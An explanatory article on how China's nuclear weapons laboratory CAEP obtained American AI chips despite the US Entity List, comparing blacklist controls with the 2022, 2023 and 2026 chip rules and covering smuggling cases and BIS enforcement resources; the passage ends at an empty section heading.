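# The China Academy of Engineering Physics and US Export Controls on AI Chips

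## What the nuclear weapons laboratory bought, and why the blacklist did not stop it

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is the state body that researches, develops and tests China's nuclear weapons. It was founded in 1958 and is based in Mianyang, Sichuan province. Its physicists helped develop China's first hydrogen bomb, and it also does research in computer science, electrical engineering and other fields. Computers are central to its weapons work. Since the test-ban treaty of 1996, nuclear laboratories have often used supercomputers to simulate the nuclear tests they no longer carry out, according to The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023).

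The United States put CAEP on an export blacklist in June 1997. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that CAEP had nevertheless bought chips from the American firms Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times since 2020, through resellers in China. The purchases included graphics processors, which can also train and run AI systems. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful graphics processors to China. The agency that enforces the blacklist also enforces these restrictions, and it faces the same resale market in China.

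### A list of names

Export controls require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. The Commerce Control List describes the sensitive items in technical terms. Items that the regulations cover but the list does not describe fall into a class called EAR99, and sellers can usually ship them without a licence.

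The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people, and sets a licence requirement for each. Specialists call this an end-user control because the restriction depends on who gets the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds for listing, according to its *Entity List* page. For CAEP, the requirement covers every item "subject to the EAR", an important technical term. A seller needs a licence to supply CAEP even with an EAR99 item that a nearby university could buy without one.

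On paper, the restriction still applies after goods leave the United States. The regulation behind the list, section 744.16 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR, covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", in which goods change hands within a single foreign country. A Chinese shop therefore needs the US government's permission to sell a covered chip to a Chinese laboratory on the list.

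CAEP went onto the Entity List on 30 June 1997, among the first Chinese institutions to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has amended the entry several times since, most sharply in June 2020. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) replaced case-by-case review of applications to supply CAEP with a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. It also added ten organisations that CAEP owned or operated, or that had direct ties to it, on the ground that they had procured American goods for activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Some were research centres, and others were trading firms such as China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation and Sichuan Dingcheng Material Trade. Four of the ten had an address at 64 Mianshan Road, Mianyang, which BIS added to CAEP's own entry in the same rule.

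By mid-2020 BIS knew that CAEP bought through companies with other names, and it had made the licensing policy about as strict as the list allows. (The Journal reports that BIS added seventeen aliases that month. The entry does list seventeen, but BIS describes the changes as new addresses, a corrected postcode and the stricter review policy.) The purchases the Journal uncovered took place in the two and a half years before January 2023, so most, if not all, were made under the stricter policy.

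### What the Journal found

In *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, which the Wall Street Journal published on 29 January 2023, Lin and Strumpf drew on CAEP's procurement documents and on scientific papers its researchers had published over the previous decade. The procurement documents included tenders, which are public notices inviting suppliers to bid.

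The count of at least a dozen purchases comes from the procurement documents. The most detailed example is a tender from November 2020, five months after BIS tightened the listing. CAEP sought computing systems containing 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, four of which were V100s, then a high-end Nvidia processor for data centres. Many of the purchases were for a CAEP laboratory that studies computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of how liquids and gases move. This broad field includes the modelling of nuclear explosions. Small Chinese companies filled most of the tenders. CAEP also looked for integrated circuits from other American makers, and in September 2022 it sought a contractor to service circuit boards designed by the US firm Cadence. Cadence told the Journal that it follows all US export rules.

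These were good chips, but none had come onto the market in the previous two years. Most were 7- to 14-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean denser circuits), many of which Chinese factories had trouble making in volume. Versions of two of the product lines, Intel's Xeon Gold and Nvidia's GeForce RTX, were on sale on Taobao, one of China's largest shopping sites.

The reporters found that at least 34 of the research papers mentioned using American chips, for tasks such as analysing data and generating algorithms. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of these described work that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six were about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small fusion reactions like those in a thermonuclear weapon. The seventh was about fluid dynamics and the mechanics of explosions. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who reviewed the papers,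 said that countries use such fusion experiments to refine their computer codes for maintaining warheads they can no longer test. Ian Stewart, who also reviewed them and directs the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Washington, said that gaining insight into nuclear weapons is a primary reason for this research.

That is solid evidence that the chips arrived, but much weaker evidence of how many arrived and what they were used for. "At least a dozen" counts the purchases that two reporters could find, and a weapons laboratory may well buy things without advertising for them. A tender records what the buyer asked for, which may differ from what the supplier delivered. The papers cannot be matched to the purchases. One fusion paper from March 2022 lists an Intel Core i7-7800X and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, desktop parts from 2017 that the laboratory could have owned for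 years. No document links a particular chip to a particular piece of weapons work, and fusion research also has civilian aims. The month before the article appeared, the US Energy Department had announced a breakthrough in fusion energy from the same technique. The record does not show how much slower CAEP's work would have been on other hardware.

A laboratory can also use American chips without buying them. In 2017 researchers at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which BIS treats as an alias of CAEP, wrote about the role of Intel processors in Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer. BIS added the machine's owner, a national computing centre in Guangzhou, to the Entity List only in 2015, after concluding that Chinese researchers had used Tianhe-2 for calculations related to nuclear explosions. Until then, the centre could expand the machine with legally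 imported parts while a blacklisted institute ran its work there.

### From the factory to Mianyang

Neither Nvidia nor Intel may supply CAEP without a licence, yet it bought their chips from resellers in China. Lin and Strumpf documented these final sales but did not trace any single chip back to its maker. The earlier steps are the ordinary path of mass-market electronics, and each can be lawful.

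First, the manufacturer sells in bulk to distributors and computer makers. The US did not require a licence to supply such products to ordinary customers in China. Chip sales worldwide came to $556 billion in 2021, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, put China's share at over a third. Nvidia told the Journal that the chips in CAEP's research were general-purpose graphics chips found in consumer PCs, and argued that with millions of PCs sold worldwide, no company can monitor where each one ends up. Intel said that it complies with export rules and sanctions, and that its distributors and customers must do the same.

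Nvidia's description fits a GeForce card better than a V100, which people don't buy for home computers. Nvidia also markets the two product families as more different than they are. The Register pointed out that the GTX 1080 Ti in the CAEP paper uses the same chip as the Tesla P40, a data-centre product, though the cards differ in memory, clock speed and the number of active processing units. A laboratory that cannot get the data-centre card can still do a good deal with the gaming one.

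The distributor then sells the chips to smaller server builders, wholesalers and Taobao shops. By then the chips are in China, among a great many identical ones, and belong to Chinese companies that are not on any list. BIS told the Journal that both American and foreign companies must check that goods do not reach listed entities, but conceded that once mass-market products pass through several parties, "full visibility on ultimate end users is a large undertaking". Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded in the committee's statement *McCaul on Reports China’s Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*, "Our government doesn't have time to complain that these problems are tough." He also announced a review of the bureau's policies and procedures.

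Finally, CAEP publishes a tender, and a small company wins it and delivers the chips, often inside a finished computing system. This is the only sale in the chain to which the Entity List applies, and both parties are in China. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former senior Commerce Department official, said it is "insanely difficult to enforce" the restrictions on transactions overseas.

The blacklist is weak because the companies with the most reason to obey US law do not know who the last buyer will be. BIS could fine Nvidia and Intel or cut off their exports, but they cannot see where their chips end up. The small reseller knows the buyer, because the tender came from CAEP, and has much less to fear from BIS. The presumption of denial introduced in June 2020 could not fix this, because it affects only those who apply for a licence, and a reseller of this kind does not apply. An earlier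 Journal investigation had found that the US approved 94 percent of licence applications for restricted exports to China. Critics took this as a sign of lax licensing, but stricter licensing would not have stopped these sales.

The Register wrote that CAEP had likely used shell companies, firms that exist to hide the real buyer. Lin and Strumpf quote Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, on the Chinese military's ability to get round end-user controls in this way, but they do not identify any of CAEP's suppliers as a shell. The distinction matters because BIS can find and list a shell that CAEP owns, as it did with the trading firms in 2020, but if it lists an independent seller that won a tender, another can bid next time.

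In September 2025, a BIS rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed entities hold at least 50 percent. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) soon suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, the restrictions therefore generally apply only to the parties named on the list. Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover a reseller that CAEP does not own.

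Stewart proposed barring distributors from selling this technology when they do not know the end user. This would put the duty to check on firms that are few enough to supervise and that depend on American suppliers. It looks workable for servers and data-centre processors, which sell in larger orders to institutional buyers. For graphics cards on a shopping site, it would mean questioning every customer, and a reseller planning to bid on a CAEP tender could lie. Exempting consumer cards would avoid that burden but leave open the route by which the GTX 1080 Ti could have reached the laboratory.

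### Whether anyone broke US law

The Journal describes the purchases as "circumventing" American restrictions, which is fair given the purpose of the restrictions. But a tender cannot show whether a given sale was illegal. The licence requirement covers only items subject to the EAR, and American-branded chips are not always subject to it.

The EAR cover goods located in the United States and US-origin goods anywhere in the world, so a processor that Intel makes in the United States remains covered after passing through warehouses in China. A chip made abroad comes under the rules in one of two main ways. Under the US-content test, it is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, in most cases 25 percent for goods going to China. Under the foreign-direct-product test, a foreign-made item is covered if it is the "direct product" of certain American software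 or technology, as EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* explains. Since most of the world's chip factories use American tools and design software, this test can reach very far, but it comes in several versions, and each applies only to specified items, destinations or recipients.

Nvidia designs its chips in California and has contract manufacturers in Asia make them. Suppose a GeForce card goes from a factory in Taiwan to an assembler in China, then to a wholesaler, then to CAEP, without ever entering the United States. American design alone does not give the card US origin, and American parts may account for little of its value. Unless a foreign-direct-product rule applies, the sale to CAEP may fall outside US jurisdiction. Lin and Strumpf note that overseas manufacture can put American-designed chips beyond US export rules.

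BIS can apply a broader foreign-direct-product rule to an organisation on the Entity List by adding a footnote to its entry. Footnote 1 does this for the telecommunications company Huawei and its designated affiliates. In October 2022 BIS created footnote 4 and attached it to 28 Chinese entities involved in supercomputing and military modernisation. CAEP does not appear to have footnote 4, although it seems an obvious candidate. Its entry had no footnote when BIS reprinted it in June 2020, and none appears in a later copy in the University of Georgia's *Foreign Universities Listed as Parties of Concern by the Commerce Department*. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) shows that the 28 entities all joined the list between 2015 and 2021, so they do not include CAEP, which was listed in 1997. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gave the footnote to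 Chinese chip companies but did not change CAEP's entry. Another rule may have amended the entry, but on this evidence China's nuclear weapons laboratory is under a narrower restriction than some of the country's supercomputing centres.

To show a violation, an investigator would need to know where each chip was made, what went into it and whether it was ever in the United States. The investigator would also need proof of delivery, in addition to the tender. A case against a manufacturer would be even harder, because it would generally require showing that the company knew or had reason to know where its goods were going. The Journal reported no sign that Nvidia or Intel did. BIS could remove much of the doubt about jurisdiction by adding a footnote designation to CAEP's Entity List entry, but distributors would still not know which of their customers planned to bid on CAEP's next tender.

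## How the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 differ from a blacklist

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to sell chips above a set level of performance to China, whoever the buyer was. Applicants should generally expect a refusal. Specialists call this a chip-based control. A chip distributor may not know who its customers' customers are, but it can follow the rule because it knows which chips it is selling and to which country.

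A licence is now required at the start of the supply chain, such as when Nvidia sells a restricted chip to a Chinese server maker, so the chip should never reach the resale market that supplied CAEP. The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security also removes much of the doubt about jurisdiction by adding a version of the foreign-direct-product test that covers restricted chips made abroad when the seller knows they are going to China.

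### The case for restricting a whole country

The argument for controlling chip sales to all of China starts from Gregory Allen's point that the Chinese military uses shell companies. If he is right, a list of forbidden buyers will always be out of date, and the surest way to keep a chip from the military is to keep it out of the country.

BIS also argued that "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and industry, makes it harder to tell which goods will end up in weapons programmes. BIS made this point about American help for Chinese chip factories, but it also applies to the chips themselves. A university or cloud company can buy a processor for civilian reasons and later run a weapons laboratory's calculations on it.

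A drawback is that ordinary Chinese buyers lose access too. In its next major revision of the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) published the objections it had received. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls would damage American industry and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls putting American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

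A blacklist carries much less of this risk, because Nvidia loses only a few customers. A country-wide ban removes Chinese chip designers' strongest competitor from their home market. The October 2022 rule partly addresses this problem by also restricting the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. Those restrictions should slow the development of substitutes, but they also give China more reason to develop its own equipment. The controls could hold back Chinese AI for several years and still leave American firms with a stronger rival afterward.

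### The October 2022 test

The rule restricts a chip only if it passes two thresholds. One is a score of 4,800 on a measure of processing power that BIS later named total processing performance. The score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations, either of which comes to 4,800. Chips can usually do more operations when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying by bit length makes the different formats comparable.

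The other threshold is a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between the chip and other chips. This rate matters for AI because developers train large models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results.

Nvidia's A100, then a leading data-centre chip for AI, exceeded the first limit and met the second. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at 600 GB/s. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which has the same processing speed but a 400 GB/s link. The test covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so the A800 needed no licence under it. The slower link is a handicap when thousands of chips work on one model, but it makes no difference to a job that fits on a single chip.

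A separate part of the rule restricts chips by their use. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its goods will go into a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defines as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) This control covers much weaker chips, including any that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second. Both the V100 and the GTX 1080 Ti, the gaming card named in CAEP's fusion paper, meet that threshold.

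BIS cited nuclear weapons design among its reasons for the controls, but a machine would need nearly 13,000 V100s, each performing about 7.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second, to count as a supercomputer. The tender that CAEP published in November 2020 asked for four. The supercomputer control also shares the blacklist's weakness of depending on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans.

### The October 2023 revision

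BIS revised the test on 17 October 2023 and removed the transfer rate from it. A score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a data-centre chip, so the A800, like the A100, needed a licence.

A test based on the score alone would have left another way round. A customer could buy a larger number of smaller chips and combine them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's die (the piece of silicon that holds its circuits) in square millimetres. The revised rule has two tiers:

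- The upper tier covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density test catches some chips made by dividing a larger design. If Nvidia split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could combine three to recover the original processing power. But each would also have a third of the A100's 826 square millimetres, so its density would still be about 6.0, and it would fall into the upper tier. If Nvidia split the design into four, each chip would score 1,248 and escape the controls, but the buyer would have to connect and power four times as many chips.

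BIS set looser rules for gaming chips. The rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. For consumer chips above that score, and for data-centre chips in the lower tier, BIS created an exception to the licence requirement. An exporter to China notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. The exception does not cover military buyers or override the Entity List.

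This distinction avoids restricting an ordinary consumer market, but it depends partly on how a company advertises its products. A gaming card such as the GTX 1080 Ti can use the same chip as a data-centre product.

The 2022 controls applied to China, and BIS extended them to Macau in January 2023. The revision also required licences for exports to many more countries that raised US concerns about national security or missile technology or were under a US arms embargo, except for some close partners. BIS would by default refuse applications for Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and would generally approve the others by default. Chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country needed a licence wherever the company received them.

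### Did the CAEP report prompt the revision?

The US moved to chip-based controls before the Journal reported on CAEP. The government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports in late August 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022) traces the new approach to a speech on 16 September by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the extension to Macau on 18 January 2023, eleven days before the Journal's article.

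The October 2023 revision came almost nine months after the Journal's article. BIS said that the revision drew on public comments, the intelligence community and "open-source reporting", which could include the article. But the reporting that BIS goes on to describe is about Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries or used data centres abroad. Neither this explanation nor the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), mentions CAEP, so neither supports the idea that the article led to the revision. The revision is also an unlikely response to the article because its thresholds leave out the chips that CAEP is known to have used.

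### CAEP's chips under both rules

The V100 was the strongest Nvidia chip that the Journal named in CAEP's tenders. It performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,000. The October 2022 rule does not restrict it, because the score is below 4,800 and its 300 GB/s link is half the required speed. (The 2022 rule counts the longest number going into or out of an operation, and a V100 can produce 32-bit results from 16-bit inputs. Even on that reading it scores only 4,000.)

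The October 2023 rule also considers a chip's performance density, which is its score divided by its die area. The V100 scores 2,000 and its die measures about 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.5. A chip with that score falls under the rule only if its density is at least 3.2, so this rule does not cover the V100 either.

The GTX 1080 Ti is far below both limits. It performs about 11.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 360. Its die has an area of 471 square millimetres, so its density is 0.8.

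Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in October 2022, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 5,300. The 2022 rule did not cover it because its connection to other chips was too slow. In 2023 its score alone was enough to bring it under the rule, and it was too powerful for the consumer exemption, although an exporter could use the notification procedure. The table gives rounded figures based on Nvidia's specifications.

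| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 360 | 0.8 | 32 | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 300 | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 8.7 | 64 | Not restricted | Restricted, with notification procedure |

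Neither rule would therefore have stopped a Chinese reseller from importing V100s. Only the Entity List stood between those chips and CAEP.

BIS wanted to restrict chips that can train advanced AI, which relies on huge numbers of low-precision operations. Physicists often need 64-bit arithmetic for their simulations, because small rounding errors build up over many steps. The rule counts only a chip's best result in any format, so 64-bit speed rarely affects the score. An RTX 4090 scores more than twice as high as a V100 but does 64-bit arithmetic at about a sixth of the speed. The V100, which the rule doesn't restrict, may well be better for some of CAEP's simulations.

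### The rules in 2026

Since January 2026, the policy for some powerful chips has again depended on the buyer. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month, BIS issued a rule that provides for case-by-case review of applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, subject to security and supply requirements.

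The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and almost eight times the score of a V100. The United States gains sales and perhaps slows the growth of Chinese competitors. But BIS must again judge whether an approved customer is what it appears to be and whether the chips will stay with that customer, a problem the country-wide ban had avoided.

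In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also moved the existing requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to another part of the regulations. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 without a formal replacement, some companies wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

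Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese technology companies obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China needs a licence, wherever the company is located. BIS maintained that this had been the law continuously since November 2023, but officials argued among themselves over whether the administration had accidentally opened a gap. Because the requirement depends on who owns the customer, a seller that checked only the customer's address could easily have missed it.

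On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for a meeting with Xi Jinping, the administration released a broader rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule aims to reduce illegal diversion by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the seller meets reporting requirements, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

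The same rule restricts access to chips that never enter China. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. BIS counts networked data centres together if they work as one. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and gives data centres already above the threshold 90 days to obtain a licence.

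This comes closer to addressing the problem of Tianhe-2, a supercomputer that a blacklisted institute could use without buying a chip. But the threshold suits companies that train large AI models, and a weapons laboratory can do useful work with far less computing power. If all 49 Nvidia chips in CAEP's 2020 tender had been V100s, their combined score would have been 98,000, less than 1 percent of the limit.

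## Smuggling, enforcement funding and checks on customers

Chinese organisations get American chips in breach of US rules by two main routes. The first is buying from small suppliers inside China, as CAEP did. Its V100s had needed no licence to enter the country, so the final sale, to CAEP, was the only one that US rules might forbid. The second is smuggling in chips that do need a licence, usually through a company in a third country. The smugglers' offence is bringing the chips into China, and the final buyer may be an ordinary technology firm that is on no blacklist.

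### Blacklisted buyers inside China

Almost four years after the Journal's report, institutions on the Entity List still publish records of buying American chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and the US blacklisted it in 2001. In October 2026 its management school bought two Nvidia H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000) from the Chinese supplier Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Reuters found the record on the university's website. The US began allowing some H200 sales to China in January 2026, but BIS still normally refuses licences to supply this university.

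The university also rents computing power from Chinese companies. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth about 441,000 yuan each, for access to servers with eight H200s apiece. Each contract cost half as much as the two chips the management school bought. The university also rented servers with A100s and A800s, and in April one of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s. The institute wanted them for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Many of CAEP's purchases were for a laboratory that also does fluid-dynamics simulations.

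Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a smaller order. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, on the Entity List since 2021, announced that a Tianjin company had won a 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) contract to supply an unspecified quantity ("one batch") of RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers. The standard RTX 5090 needs a licence for China, but Nvidia also makes versions for the Chinese market, and the centre did not specify which one it bought. The DGX Spark is sold openly in China, so, like CAEP's V100s, it can enter the country lawfully, and a problem arises only when a shop sells it to a restricted customer.

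It is less clear whether the H200s came in under one of this year's licences or were smuggled. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, and those for the university contained little about where the chips came from. A blacklisted buyer can therefore benefit from smuggling without taking part in it.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers made by Super Micro, an American company. The defendants were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, whose allegations prosecutors have yet to prove at trial.

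Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers containing restricted chips as though for its own use. The defendants and the executives then prepared false documents so that Super Micro would approve the orders. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which it gives a specific figure for diversion.

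The defendants allegedly deceived two sets of inspectors. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the machines were non-working replicas and the real ones had already gone to China. In December the Commerce Department visited for a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where they should be. Just before the visit, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

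Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and cut ties with Sun.

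Other prosecutions involve similar deceptions. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer of chips bound for China. In Houston, they allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Schemes like these leave evidence for investigators because somebody has to lie to an American seller or to customs, but CAEP's suppliers may not have needed to lie to anyone.

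### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Tavenner does not name the source, but it is probably *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which gives a central estimate of 466,000 and a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips have as much computing power as about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, or roughly a third of China's total.

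Epoch reached its estimate by combining the results of two methods, giving the first more weight. The first method starts with publicly alleged diversions, which total about 157,000 chips. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false or overstated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected schemes. The second method starts with resellers in China, where reselling restricted chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers.

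The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that the authorities and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a middle value of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are loose comparisons. Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for more than four-fifths of the alleged chips in the known cases. The Megaspeed figure comes from press reports that the company imported about 50,000 more Nvidia processors than Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of these extra processors went to China.

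Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch's, but they are weak confirmation because the three are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips. Epoch borrowed part of its method from that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as a starting point for its own estimate. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

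Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that smuggling happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes.

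Even if BIS stopped every smuggler, a weapons laboratory could still buy unrestricted chips like CAEP's V100s from a local shop.

### Would a bigger budget help?

BIS has licensing officers who review export applications, agents who investigate violations, and officers abroad who carry out end-use checks. It makes some of these checks before granting a licence, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery, as in the Super Micro case. Tavenner adds that BIS finds leads in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips and companies' reports of their own violations.

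Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for fiscal 2024. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a bill that would provide $414.2 million, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Congress had not yet enacted the bill. The $450 million request is less than a fifth of what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers.

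The argument for more funding is that enforcement requires staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that the bureau's limited resources have made cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible". To follow a server from California to Taiwan to a warehouse in Southeast Asia, agents need to visit each place and have time to compare shipping records. A rushed inspector may only count boxes instead of opening them and switching on the machines.

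Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, agree that BIS is short of money but argue that even $450 million would not close the gap. They favour methods that do not depend on hiring many more officials. For example, software could compare licences with invoices and shipping records, and a central register could show who owned each chip. They also want BIS to accredit private auditors to inspect sites and review exporters' checks on their customers, though no such accreditation system exists yet.

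Auditors could add capacity quickly, but those chosen and paid by exporters may be reluctant to upset a client. BIS would need to re-inspect a sample of their work and remove auditors who miss too much. Outside auditors might also help in cases like Super Micro's, where prosecutors allege that a founder worked against the company's own compliance team.

Extra money for BIS would have limited effect if its leaders wanted quick approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

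In CAEP's case, better use of data would probably have helped more than a larger staff. Two newspaper reporters found the laboratory's purchases in its published tenders. A few analysts who read Chinese, with software to search procurement sites for the names and addresses on the Entity List, could have found them sooner. Auditors would have been less useful because they would have examined Nvidia and its direct customers, which were several sales removed from CAEP.

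Finding a tender is much easier than stopping the sale. BIS could warn Nvidia's distributors about each winning bidder, but CAEP might then stop publishing its tenders, and BIS would lose its best source. The warnings still look worthwhile because they are cheap and a reseller with other customers may not want to lose its supply of American chips over one contract.

### What a seller must know about its customers

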